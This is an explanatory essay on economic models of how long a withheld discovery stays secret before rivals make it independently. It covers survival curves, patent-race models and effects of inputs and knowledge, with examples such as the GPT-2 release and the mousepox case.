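# Models of how long a withheld discovery stays secret before others make it independently

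## The question and the basic tools

A withheld discovery is one that its discoverer has chosen not to disclose. The discoverer may be a firm with a new manufacturing process, an intelligence agency with a software flaw, or a laboratory that has learned something it considers dangerous. Other groups may later make the same discovery independently, and the first group's silence then no longer holds them back. Economists who study patent races and analysts who study dangerous information both treat the time until this happens as random. The probability that it happens by a given date depends on how many groups are searching, what they spend, and whether the inputs they need exist yet.

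These models inform a group's decision to publish a discovery or withhold it. Withholding delays rivals' access to the discovery, but the group gives up credit and denies the finding to people who would have put it to good use. A rival here is any other group that could make or obtain the same discovery, whether or not it knows it is in a race. A group that withholds this year can still publish next year, whereas *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release dangerous technical knowledge permanently. But keeping the option to publish later has little benefit if rivals are about to make the discovery themselves, so the group needs to estimate how long it has before they do.

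### Delay as a difference between two worlds

The delay is how much later rivals can use the insight if the discoverer withholds it instead of publishing it. Not every reader can act on a paper the day it comes out, so counting from today to the date of rediscovery can mismeasure the delay. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a framework for deciding whether to publish AI research that someone might misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe what it takes to use a published result. People have to read and understand it, and they may also need a large further investment and a good deal of complementary knowledge.

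A rival takes time T to make a withheld discovery itself, and then time B to put it to use. The rival would take time A to put a published version to use. Withholding therefore moves the date of use from A to T + B, a delay of T + B − A. If this is negative, the delay is zero, because publication would not have slowed down a rival that was about to make the discovery. When A and B are equal, the delay is T. B is probably shorter than A, because a group that finds a result itself gains know-how that a reader lacks, and the delay is then shorter than T.

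Withholding a discovery may do little against either the ablest or the weakest rivals. A group with world-class staff will soon make the discovery anyway, and a group that could not apply the published version would have gained nothing from it. Shevlane and Dafoe place the actors who benefit most from publication in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they are able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

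### "It would be found anyway"

The common argument against withholding a discovery, that somebody else would make it anyway, is incomplete because it leaves out when. Haggstrom (2014) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that the value of making a discovery is the value of having the result earlier, not the value of the result itself. By the same reasoning, if publication gives rivals a dangerous method two years early, it adds two years of danger.

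The argument came up in February 2019, when OpenAI decided not to immediately release the trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of the larger versions of GPT-2, its text-generating system, because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that holding back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also told Shevlane and Dafoe that publication of software flaws is often delayed by only about a month, whereas OpenAI took several months. The software comparison is the better argument because it at least concerns the length of the delay. The rebuilding is weak evidence about rediscovery because the students worked from what OpenAI had already made public, so their speed is relevant to A but hardly at all to T.

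Shevlane and Dafoe raise a different objection, that when the "somebody else" is another research group that will soon publish, researchers should ignore that and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes sense as a rule of conduct, since if every group publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction becomes self-fulfilling. But a forecast of the delay has to account for the other group's paper, which ends the delay whatever the group's reasons for publishing.

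The value of secrecy also depends on who might otherwise make the discovery. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) considers an easily discovered finding that bad actors could misuse. Publishing it does little extra harm if the worry is a few highly sophisticated actors, who probably know it already or soon will. But publication can be risky if the worry is a large number of unsophisticated actors, because many of them would never have discovered it alone. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds that rediscovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less so for the rest.

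In the mousepox case of 2001, Australian researchers had found that a genetically altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus, which raised the fear that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because it thought another group might make such a change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Another team at the researchers' institution argued that the result could have been predicted. Both are claims about T, but Lewis and colleagues' account gives no numerical estimate for either.

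### The hazard rate and the survival curve

One cannot put a date on T, but one can reason about the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a rival makes the discovery now, given that no rival has made it yet. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues write the chance of discovery between t and t + dt, conditional on no discovery before t, as the hazard rate times dt.

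The rate determines the survival curve S(t), the probability that the discovery is still unknown to rivals after time t. The curve starts at 1, which assumes that no rival has the discovery already. In each short interval it loses a fraction, rate × dt, of whatever is left, as a radioactive sample does. For a constant rate λ the result is

S(t) = exp(−λt).

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that five rivals search independently, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. The secret survives only if all five fail, so their survival probabilities multiply, the rates in the exponents add, and the combined rate is 0.5 a year. The chance of rediscovery in the first year is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, rather than 50%, because the rate applies only to the probability that the secret has survived so far. A rate can exceed one, and the average wait is about ten weeks at 5 a year, compared with a century at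 0.01 a year. S(t) eventually falls to zero at either rate, so "it would be found anyway" is true in both cases.

A constant rate has an odd consequence, which economists call memorylessness: past search does not bring success nearer. If the five rivals have searched for three years and found nothing, their expected remaining wait is still two years, just as it was on the first day. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, traces this to the exponential distribution of success times and objects that in such models a firm's accumulated knowledge has no value. One can drop the assumption and keep the rest. If the rate changes over time, the product λt gives way to the area under the rate from time 0 to time t:

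S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

Fudenberg and colleagues use this form for two firms whose rates rise with experience, with the sum of the two rates inside the integral.

### Three answers to "how long?"

The mean wait is the area under the survival curve, which equals 1/λ when the rate is constant. The median is the time by which rediscovery is as likely as not. Solving exp(−λt) = ½ gives a median of ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. For the five rivals, the mean is 2 years, the median is about 1.4 years, and the secret has a 61% chance of lasting at least one year.

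The mean wait exceeds the median because a wait cannot be shorter than zero but can be very long. The secret lasts longer than the mean only 37% of the time. The longest tenth of waits, those over 4.6 years, account for a third of the two-year mean.

One also cannot calculate the other figures from the mean without knowing the shape of the curve. In the last row of the table, the rivals spend the first year without some enabling input (something they need to make the discovery), and after that their combined rate is 1 a year. All the rates are assumptions.

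| Assumed situation | Mean wait | Median wait | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, rate 0.1 a year | 10 years | 6.9 years | 90% | 74% |
| Five rivals, combined rate 0.5 a year | 2 years | 1.4 years | 61% | 22% |
| Rate 0 for one year, then 1 a year | 2 years | 1.7 years | 100% | 14% |

The two situations with a mean of 2 years call for different plans. A discoverer who needs exactly one year to prepare a defence is safe in one of them, but in the other faces a 39% risk that someone else will make the discovery within that year.

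The right figure depends on what the time is for. Someone who needs a fixed period should use the curve's probability that the secret lasts that long. For example, Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. At a combined rate of 0.5 a year, a secret has a 94% chance of lasting six weeks, and the two-year mean is irrelevant to that decision. If every extra month is worth about the same, the right figure is the mean, with the long tail included. The median is useful mainly for an even bet on the date.

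The same arithmetic gives the mean delay that withholding causes. If the five rivals would need six months to put a published version to use but only two months to use their own discovery, withholding delays them only if none of them makes the discovery within the first four months. There is a 15% chance that one of them does. Otherwise, the mean remaining wait at four months is still two years, and all of it counts as delay. The mean delay is therefore 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 years, compared with a mean wait of 2 years.

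### Where the models come from

The mathematics comes from the economics of patent races. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979), identical firms each spend a sum x, and the first to finish takes the prize. Each firm's completion date is random, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate h(x). Loury wanted to know how much competition is good for innovation, but his model also includes the quantity a silent discoverer needs, which is the date at which the first competitor succeeds. That date also follows an exponential distribution, with a rate equal to the sum of the competitors' rates. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde 1980) revised the model, and a long literature followed. The model does not fit exactly, because a patent race stops at the first success, whereas a silent discoverer has already succeeded and is waiting for the next success.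 Firms in a patent race also know that there is a prize and set their spending accordingly, while a silent discoverer's rivals may not know that there is anything to find.

The concern with secrecy comes from work on information hazards, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The paper catalogues hazards but gives no rates, and it sets aside the question of how common or serious the harms are.

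The distinction between ideas and data still helps a discoverer decide which step to time. If the idea is the hard part and is already public, holding back the data gains only the time rivals need to work out the details. If the data are the hard part, a public idea may help rivals very little. Lewis and colleagues argue similarly that when findings are dangerous only in combination, the pieces that are hardest to discover carry the greatest hazard, and that the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique rather than an experimental result.

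### Rediscovery, theft, leaks and copying

Independent rediscovery means that a rival makes the discovery by its own search, without theft, leaks or copying. Bostrom mentions that a rival can also get the discovery through spies who obtain blueprints, through leaks, by taking a product apart, or by hiring away the people who made it. Shevlane and Dafoe add sharing among potential attackers. The discovery stays secret only until independent rediscovery or one of these other routes succeeds.

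If the original discoverer had never made the discovery, an independent rediscoverer would still have made it, but a thief would have had nothing to steal. Physical security and non-disclosure agreements protect against theft and leaks but have no effect on a rival's own search. In historical evidence, a count of all the secrets that rivals came to hold will overstate rediscovery if some were stolen. A survival curve based only on independent search gives an upper limit on the probability that a secret is still kept, because any chance of theft or leakage lowers that probability.

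Rediscoveries prompted by a hint are hard to classify. The rival still does its own search, but it would not have succeeded so soon without the hint. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will try to replicate it and succeed. Concealment can have a similar effect, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in exploring it. It is convenient to count these cases as independent rediscovery at a higher hazard rate. If a discoverer shows its results but keeps its method secret, the earlier hazard rate therefore no longer applies.

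## How the number of rivals and their spending set the rate

A discoverer rarely knows its rivals' discovery rates, but it may know roughly how many groups are searching and how much money they have. Patent-race models turn those two estimates into a rate using a function h(x), the hazard rate of a group that spends x.

### Adding up the rivals

In Loury's model, a firm that spends x still has a chance exp(−h(x)t) of having found nothing by time t. Firms search independently, so their chances of failure multiply, as the five rivals' did:

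exp(−h(x₁)t) × … × exp(−h(xₙ)t) = exp(−[h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)]t).

The right-hand side is the survival curve of a single exponential wait whose rate, H, is the sum of the rivals' separate rates. The five rivals in the running example are therefore equivalent to one searcher with a rate of 0.5 a year. The mean wait is 2 years, and the chance of rediscovery within the first 11 weeks is 10%.

The same reasoning gives each rival's chance of being first. Rival i succeeds between t and t + dt, with nobody ahead of it, with probability h(xᵢ)dt × exp(−Ht). Adding these probabilities up to date t gives

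[h(xᵢ)/H] × [1 − exp(−Ht)].

The chance that a particular rival makes the discovery first, and does so by time t, is the product of two factors. The first is the rival's share of the total rate, which Hunt (2001), in *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, also uses as a firm's chance of winning. The second is the chance that anyone has succeeded by t. Because the rival's share does not depend on t, knowing the date of the first success does not help identify who achieved it.

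The wait depends only on the rivals' total rate, so one laboratory with a rate of 0.3 counts for as much as three with a rate of 0.1. Each additional rival of the same strength shortens the wait by less than the one before. If each has a rate of 0.1 a year, a second rival cuts the mean wait from 10 years to 5, a sixth cuts it by four months, and an eleventh by about one month. Overlooking a rival therefore matters little when there are many, but it is a serious mistake when there are only one or two.

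Adding the rivals' rates together assumes that they succeed or fail independently. If all five are following the same approach, a dead end would stop them all, so together they are little more likely to make the discovery than one rival alone.

### What rivals choose to spend

Rivals set their budgets in response to each other. In the earlier models of Kamien and Schwartz, a firm faced one fixed rate for all its rivals combined. In his doctoral thesis, *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development* (1978), Lee recounts Loury's objection that this ignores how rivals' decisions depend on one another. Loury looked instead for a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's spending is the best reply to what the others spend.

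Let V be the value of the prize on the day a firm wins it, r the discount rate, and a the combined rate of the firm's competitors. The firm pays x at the start, whatever happens later. Its expected profit in Loury's model is

V h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x,

and the best x satisfies

V h′(x)(a + r)/(a + h(x) + r)² = 1,

where h′(x) is the extra rate that one more unit of money buys. The left-hand side is the return on that last unit. A larger a lowers the return, unless the firm is faster than all its competitors put together, which cannot happen among identical firms. An extra rival therefore leads each firm to spend less.

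Lee and Wilde kept the race but changed how firms pay for it. Their firm pays a fixed sum F at the start and then x a year until somebody wins, so its expected profit is

(V h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F.

Call the fraction W, the value of still being in the race. The condition for the best x then simplifies to

h′(x)(V − W) = 1.

A firm that wins receives V but gives up W, the value of still being in the race. An extra rival lowers W, which raises the gain from winning, V − W, so each firm spends more.

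Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the disagreement to when firms pay their costs. If a firm spends all the money at the start, an extra rival lowers its expected reward without reducing its costs. If the firm pays as it works, an extra rival also reduces its expected costs, because the race is likely to end sooner. She considers the second case more realistic, since firms can and would stop work once a competitor had the patent.

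A worked example shows how much this affects the wait. In it, a firm's rate is proportional to the square root of its spending, the discount rate is 5% a year, and the prize in each model is just large enough for five firms to settle at a rate of 0.1 each. A sixth firm then joins.

| Assumed race | Spending per firm | Rate per firm | Combined rate | Mean wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
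| Five firms | 1 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 2.00 years |
| Six firms, budgets unchanged | 1 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 1.67 years |
| Six firms, Loury | 0.87 | 0.093 | 0.56 | 1.79 years |
| Six firms, Lee and Wilde | 1.04 | 0.102 | 0.61 | 1.64 years |

With more firms, the first success comes sooner in both models, though in Loury's model this requires a stability condition, roughly that when one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only slightly. Lee's thesis states that extra firms delay the first success in Loury's model, but Reinganum's account and the arithmetic in the table both contradict this. The two papers disagree about whether each firm spends more or less when rivals are added, but this difference changes the mean wait by less than two months. At least on these assumptions, a discoverer learns more about the wait from counting its rivals than from finding out how they pay for research.

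In Reinganum's own model, firms can change their effort during the race. A firm acquires knowledge at a rate u, at a cost of u²/2, and its hazard rate is λu. Past search does not bring a firm closer to success here either, yet its hazard rate rises over time, so a rising rate does not prove that rivals are learning anything. The rate rises because the prize has the same present value whenever it is won, while later costs are discounted. Firms therefore delay some of their effort and increase it as they approach the date at which they would abandon the project.

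Extra rivals raise each firm's effort in this model too, but only slightly. Long before the final date, a sixth firm raises the others' effort by about 2%. The size of the prize matters far more, since doubling it doubles each firm's effort and hence its rate. If rivals behave like this, rediscovery should be more common for ideas that people know will be big, as Clancy found.

These results assume that the winner takes everything. Reinganum also considers firms that can copy the winner immediately and at no cost. A larger reward for copying lowers every firm's effort but does not end the search, because a firm that only waits risks nobody ever succeeding. In one of her examples, the innovator and imitators share the market equally, and each firm's effort falls as the number of firms grows. Multiplying her formula by the number of firms shows that the combined rate also falls. Adding rivals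 can therefore delay a discovery, and a field in which every firm expects to copy the others may search more slowly than a small field with strong patents.

The number of rivals also depends on the prize. Reinganum describes Dasgupta and Stiglitz's approach as a Loury-type race with entry, in which firms join until expected profit falls to zero. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980), competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. The market may also make research too fast and not risky enough. If rivals do choose the safer approaches, a discovery that came from a risky one has fewer people pursuing it than the size of the field suggests.

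### When the winner stays silent

In a patent race like Hunt's, firms keep up their chosen effort until a discovery occurs, and then they stop. If the winner stays silent, the others go on searching for a prize they believe is open, and they may be right, because nobody has patented it. Lee points out that an innovator who hides a breakthrough risks someone else making it and filing the patent first. He also observes that other researchers learn from a success that the area is workable. They don't get that encouragement when the winner stays silent, which is one reason to expect their rates to stay where they were.

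If the first searcher to succeed keeps the discovery secret, it stays secret until a second searcher succeeds. Suppose six searchers each make the discovery at a rate of 0.1 per year. Their combined rate is 0.6, so the first success takes 1.67 years on average. The five remaining rivals have a combined rate of 0.5, so the second success takes another 2 years on average. The second wait is longer because one fewer searcher is looking. The difference is larger with only two searchers, since the first success takes 5 years on average and the second takes another 10.

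A discoverer might reason that since it has only just succeeded, the others must be close. In a memoryless race they need not be. Suppose that one of the six succeeds at time t. The other five have found nothing by then, and the chance that they will still have found nothing after a further time s is

exp(−0.5(t + s))/exp(−0.5t) = exp(−0.5s).

The t cancels, so the winner's expected lead is two years whether it needed a month or ten years. The searchers are like six people each rolling a die in the hope of a six. When one succeeds, the others are no more likely to succeed on their next roll than before. The feeling that rivals are close can still be correct, for instance because a new instrument has just reached everybody or because the problem has turned out to be easy. In the first case the rate is not constant, and in the second nobody knew what it was, so the calculation has to change.

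When searchers have unequal rates, the winner's expected lead depends on the total rate minus its own. Suppose one laboratory has a rate of 0.3 and three others have 0.1 each, again making 0.6 in total. The large laboratory comes first half the time, and its expected lead is then 3.3 years, because its rivals' combined rate is only 0.3. If a small laboratory wins, its rivals' combined rate is 0.5 and its expected lead is 2 years. The strongest group in a field can expect its secrets to last longest because its rivals have the lowest combined rate, not because they have made less progress.

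Rivals who do not know that one searcher has finished may also keep spending as if it were still competing. In the table's six-firm race, the remaining five would then have a combined rate of 0.47 under Loury's assumptions, for an expected lead of 2.1 years, or 0.51 under Lee and Wilde's, for a lead of just under 2 years. The mistaken count therefore hardly changes the lead.

The expected wait depends much more on which rivals the discoverer is worried about. On average, it takes 2 years for any of the five rivals to succeed, but 10 years for one particular rival. If each rediscoverer also keeps quiet and the rest carry on searching, nearly 23 years pass on average before all five have made the discovery. The developer of a dangerous method should therefore use the total rate if worried about anyone else having it, or a single group's rate if worried only about that group being reckless.

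### What larger budgets do to the wait

The effort elasticity, x h′(x)/h(x), is the percentage rise in the hazard rate h(x) for a one percent rise in spending x. If it equals ε at every level of spending, h(x) is proportional to x^ε, and doubling a budget multiplies the rate by 2^ε.

Reinganum's model has an elasticity of 0.5. Spending is u²/2 and the hazard rate is λu, so the rate grows as the square root of spending. If all five rivals in the running example double their budgets, the combined rate rises by a factor of 1.41, from 0.5 to 0.71 a year, and the mean wait falls from 2 years to 1.41. Halving the wait would take four times the money. Other elasticities give different answers:

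| Assumed effort elasticity | Combined rate after every budget doubles | Mean wait | Chance of rediscovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.68 years | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 years | 51% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 year | 63% |

If only one of the five rivals doubles its budget, at an elasticity of 0.5, the mean wait falls by less than two months, to 1.85 years. Adding new groups raises the rate more than giving the same money to existing ones. Doubling all five budgets would bring the combined rate to 0.71 a year, while spending the same extra money on five new rivals, each as well funded as the original five were, would bring it to 1. This is because returns diminish within each group, and a new group starts afresh. In practice some of the new groups would probably be weaker or would repeat the others' work, so this comparison overstates their effect.

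The 0.5 comes from a cost function that Reinganum chose for convenience, not from data. Reinganum notes that any function with a constant elasticity gives results of the same kind. Loury leaves the shape of h more open. In Loury's model, h starts at zero and may at first rise faster than spending, for example because a laboratory needs a minimum of equipment to make any progress, but returns eventually diminish. The elasticity is 1 at the level of spending where h(x)/x, the rate per unit of money, is highest, above 1 just below that level, and below 1 beyond it.

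The two cost assumptions put firms on opposite sides of an elasticity of 1. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm that at least breaks even has an elasticity of no more than 1. In Loury's model, if firms face increasing returns at first and keep entering until profits vanish, each stops short of the most efficient scale. Setting profit to zero gives an elasticity of 1 + h/(a + r), which is always above 1, so a small rise in a firm's budget would raise its rate more than proportionally. New money for rivals that are still too small to work efficiently could therefore shorten the wait much more than the square-root rule predicts.

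### What a discovery adds when others would have made it

A firm that wins a patent race collects the whole prize, even if a competitor would have succeeded a week later and society gains only that week. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) builds this difference into a general model of risky research. Each firm chooses an entire probability distribution for the date of its breakthrough, rather than just a rate, including some chance of never having one. Firms pay more for distributions that make early success more likely.

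He then compares what a firm wants with what a planner would want who assigned every firm the same distribution. Let S(t) be the chance that a firm's competitors have all found nothing by time t, and let the prize be worth 1 on the day of the breakthrough. To the firm, a breakthrough at t is worth exp(−rt)S(t), which is the discounted prize times the chance of being first. The planner counts only the acceleration beyond what the competitors would have achieved anyway:

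∫ₜ^∞ r exp(−rs)S(s) ds.

In the running example, with an assumed discount rate of 5%, a breakthrough today is worth 1 to the firm that makes it but 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 0.09, to the planner, because the five rivals would have made the same breakthrough in two years on average. With a single rival at 0.1 a year, the planner's value rises to 0.33. This quantifies Bostrom's point about the value of having a result earlier. If the discovery does steady harm from the day rivals have it, and publication would let them use it at once, the same fraction is the share of total discounted harm that publication adds.

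Whitmeyer proves that competition makes breakthroughs come earlier than the planner would choose. By any date, a competing firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as it would be under the planner's distribution. Loury had already found that firms in his exponential race spend too much, because each ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances. Whitmeyer's result does not depend on exponential waits, but it does require the private prize to equal the discovery's social value. Lee lists reasons why innovators often capture less than the full gains from their work. These push towards too little research, so real competition could lead to either too much research or too little.

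An estimate of rivals' effort depends on the prize they hope to win. When five groups are already close to a result, a sixth that hopes to win the whole prize can still find it worth joining, even if its spending would add little to the field's progress. Its entry shortens the life of any secret that one of the others is keeping.

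## When the rate changes as inputs and knowledge build up

In a constant-rate race nothing changes until somebody succeeds. Real searches are less static, because a new instrument may arrive, an input may get cheaper, or rivals may learn from their failures. To allow for changing inputs, write the combined hazard rate as

λ(t) = n × h × m(t),

where n is the number of rivals, h is the rate of each under ordinary conditions, and m(t) is a factor for enabling inputs. The factor is 0 while rivals lack something indispensable, 1 under ordinary conditions, and above 1 when inputs are better or cheaper than that. In the running example n × h is 0.5 a year.

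As before, the survival curve follows from adding up the hazard over time. If the combined rate averages 0.2 in the first year and 0.7 in the second, the total is 0.9, and the chance that the secret lasts both years is exp(−0.9), or 41%. The median wait is the time the total takes to reach 0.693.

### A missing input and a cheaper one

Suppose all five rivals lack an input that will reach them in exactly two years. No hazard builds up before then, and afterwards the ordinary race begins:

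S(t) = 1 for the first two years, then exp(−0.5(t − 2)).

The mean wait is 4 years, made up of two years until the input is available and two for the ordinary race, and the median is 3.4 years. Extra rivals shorten the wait proportionally less than in the ordinary race. Going from five rivals to ten cuts the mean from 4 years to 3, and no number of rivals can bring it below 2 unless one of them can get the input sooner.

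Withholding a discovery that rivals would take four years to make does not always delay them by four years. If they also need the input to use the discovery, publishing today would not help them until the input arrives, so withholding delays them by only about two years. It delays them by the full four years only if they need the input to make the discovery but not to use it.

Now suppose instead that rivals have the input and it keeps getting cheaper, so that their combined rate doubles every year. A rate that starts at λ₀ and grows at a continuous rate g is λ₀exp(gt), and the hazard adds up to

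(λ₀/g) × [exp(gt) − 1].

Setting this equal to 0.693 and solving for t gives

median = ln(1 + g × 0.693/λ₀)/g.

If the rate doubles every year, g is also 0.693, because both are the natural logarithm of 2. With a starting rate of 0.5 per year, the median is 0.97 years, compared with 1.39 years if the rate stays constant.

| Assumed inputs for the five rivals | Mean wait | Median wait | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 3 years |
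|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0 years | 1.39 years | 61% | 22% |
| Missing for two years | 4.0 years | 3.39 years | 100% | 61% |
| Rate doubles every year | 1.07 years | 0.97 years | 49% | under 1% |

Doubling the rate each year shortens the mean much more than the median because it removes the long tail of secrets that last many years. The rate is 1 a year for a secret that survives the first year and 2 a year for one that survives the second.

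Growth also makes the starting rate less important. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the median would be 13.9 years in a constant-rate race but only 3.4 years with annual doubling. At 0.005, the medians would be 139 years and 6.6 years. Once the starting rate is low, each further halving adds only about a year, because the rate takes a year to double back. A discoverer who is badly wrong about today's rate can therefore still get a usable estimate if the growth continues.

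If the price of inputs halves every year and budgets stay the same, the rate of independent discovery doubles each year only if the effort elasticity is 1. At Reinganum's value of 0.5, the rate rises by 41% a year, and the median time until someone else makes the discovery is 1.13 years.

### What rivals have already learned

The factor m(t) is the same for every rival. Knowledge differs between them, and in Doraszelski's race between two firms each has its own stock of it. A firm's hazard rate is

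λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z is the knowledge left over from past effort. Effort adds to z, while forgetting and staff turnover wear it away at a rate δ. The constants λ and γ set how much current effort and old knowledge contribute, and ψ sets whether knowledge has diminishing returns (below 1), constant returns (exactly 1) or increasing returns (above 1). If γ is zero, the model reduces to Reinganum's memoryless race.

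The stock z can also stand for experiments in progress. Doraszelski's example is a laboratory growing bacterial cultures, which take time to give results. A rival with many cultures growing when the secret begins may make the discovery even if it never starts another.

When rivals build up knowledge as they search, how long the secret lasts depends on when they started. Suppose each of five rivals has a discovery rate proportional to its accumulated knowledge, which wears away at 20% a year, the figure Doraszelski uses in his main examples. Each searches at a steady pace that would eventually bring its rate to 0.1 a year. If they have searched for decades, the median wait is 1.4 years, the same as with a constant rate. If they all start on the day the secret begins, the median wait is 4.2 years, and the chance of rediscovery in the first year falls from 39% to 5%.

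In the memoryless race, the winner's expected lead did not depend on how long the discovery took. When knowledge builds up and the rivals started when the winner did, a later discovery gives a shorter lead. On the same assumptions, the median lead is 3.4 years for a discovery made after one year but 1.6 years for one made after ten, because by then the rivals have also built up ten years of knowledge.

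These figures are for fixed effort, whereas Doraszelski's firms adjust theirs. A firm that knows a lot can spend less because its existing knowledge still gives it a good chance of success. With constant or diminishing returns, the laggard therefore works harder than the leader. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that both firms eventually settle at, and the laggard starts with none. The leader has an 86% chance of winning if the race ends almost at once, but this falls to 72% if the race lasts longer.

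The result depends on the returns to knowledge. Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions and set aside a few where the computation failed. With constant returns the laggard always spent more, but with increasing returns it did so from every position in only 13% of cases. In the rest, it might hold back until it had learned enough. He also points out that his formula lets a firm succeed on old knowledge alone. If knowledge were useful only when combined with new effort, leaders would have more reason to keep spending.

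In this model, a rival that was close to the discovery when the secret began is a serious threat because its hazard rate is already high. An observer who looks only at the rival's budget could underestimate that threat, since a firm with a large stock of knowledge may be spending little for that very reason.

Doraszelski cites studies of disk drives and high-end computers in which firms behind the frontier tried to catch up. The Human Genome Project also moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged it. But the project knew about its competitor, and a discoverer who stays silent gives rivals no such reason to speed up.

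### Research in stages

Knowledge can also grow in jumps, when a firm has to finish one piece of work before it can begin the next. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, split Lee and Wilde's race into two equally difficult stages, which they compare to research and development. Each stage is memoryless, so a firm gets closer to the discovery only by completing the first.

Very short waits become unlikely because a rival who has completed neither stage must finish both. If each stage has a rate r, the chance of finishing both within a short time t is about (rt)²/2, so halving the time divides the chance by four. The chance is about (rt)^k/k! when there are k stages.

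If each rival has to complete two stages, each with a rate of 0.2 a year, a rival on its own still needs 10 years on average, as in the running example.

| Assumed position of the five rivals | Rediscovery within 3 months | Rediscovery within 1 year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, rate 0.1 each | 12% | 39% | 2.0 years |
| Two stages, all at the start | under 1% | 8% | 3.5 years |
| Two stages, one rival past the first | 5% | 24% | 2.5 years |
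| Two stages, all past the first | 22% | 63% | 1.0 year |

The mean time to rediscovery rises from 2 years to 3.5, even though no rival is slower on average. In the one-stage race, much of the risk comes from the chance that one of the five rivals succeeds early by luck, and the second stage makes this rare. But the second stage protects the discoverer only from rivals who are still in the first stage, and if just one has finished it, the chance of rediscovery within a year roughly triples.

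The table keeps the rates fixed, but in Grossman and Shapiro's model two firms choose their spending, and each can see which stage the other has reached. The leader always spends more than the follower. If the follower catches up, both spend more, because the leader now has more to lose and the follower has more to win. When a firm first falls behind, it usually cuts its spending and sometimes quits. It never raised its spending in their simulations, though they construct an example in which it would.

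Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner of a race without chance events often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor. They added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader makes the greater effort and both sides try harder as the gap narrows.

In these models, a rival that was close to the discovery threatens the secret partly because it is probably spending heavily. It has reached the last stage and, if the discoverer has stayed silent, still thinks it can be first. A rival further back would normally be discouraged to learn that it was behind, but it doesn't find out if the discoverer stays silent.

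The evidence that falling behind discourages rivals is weak. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' multi-stage model in a laboratory experiment. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, as the theory predicts, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more with progress. It therefore seems safer to assume that a trailing rival is still searching.

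### Preemption and leapfrogging

The most extreme form of discouragement is preemption, in which a small lead drives the other firm out altogether. In the simplest race that Fudenberg and colleagues describe, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent searching, and the firm cannot search faster. The prize is large enough to make the search profitable for one firm, but not for two if both continue to the end. The firm that started first, even by a day, will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the other firm does. The later firm can foresee that it would then have to quit, so it never starts, even though it would have had almost the same chance of success.

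Preemption fails if the follower can leapfrog, meaning it can overtake the leader in progress and not just finish first by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The first is a race in stages, where the less experienced firm may complete the first stage before the other. The second is a lag in information. In their example, a firm can take one step forward each period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns of its competitor's moves one period late. A firm two steps behind quits, but a firm one step behind may gamble on catching up before the leader can react. As the lag shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead is again enough to make the other firm quit.

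Searching in secret can shorten the time a discovery stays secret afterward. A close rival that saw the discoverer's progress may already have quit the search, in which case independent rediscovery could take a long time. If the progress was hidden, the rival had no reason to quit and may be close to finishing.

This reasoning requires a single prize that cannot support two searchers, so it does not apply to a government laboratory that wants the result even if someone else has it. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that a firm cannot return after quitting, though in practice one might if the leader went quiet without announcing anything.

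### When every rival waits for the same input

Rivals who wait for the same input tend to succeed at about the same time. Suppose that five rivals have prepared everything else, so that each has a rate of 1 a year once the input arrives. On average, the first succeeds about ten weeks after that, and the third within nine and a half months. Someone who looked only at the dates might suspect copying, even though each rival had worked alone.

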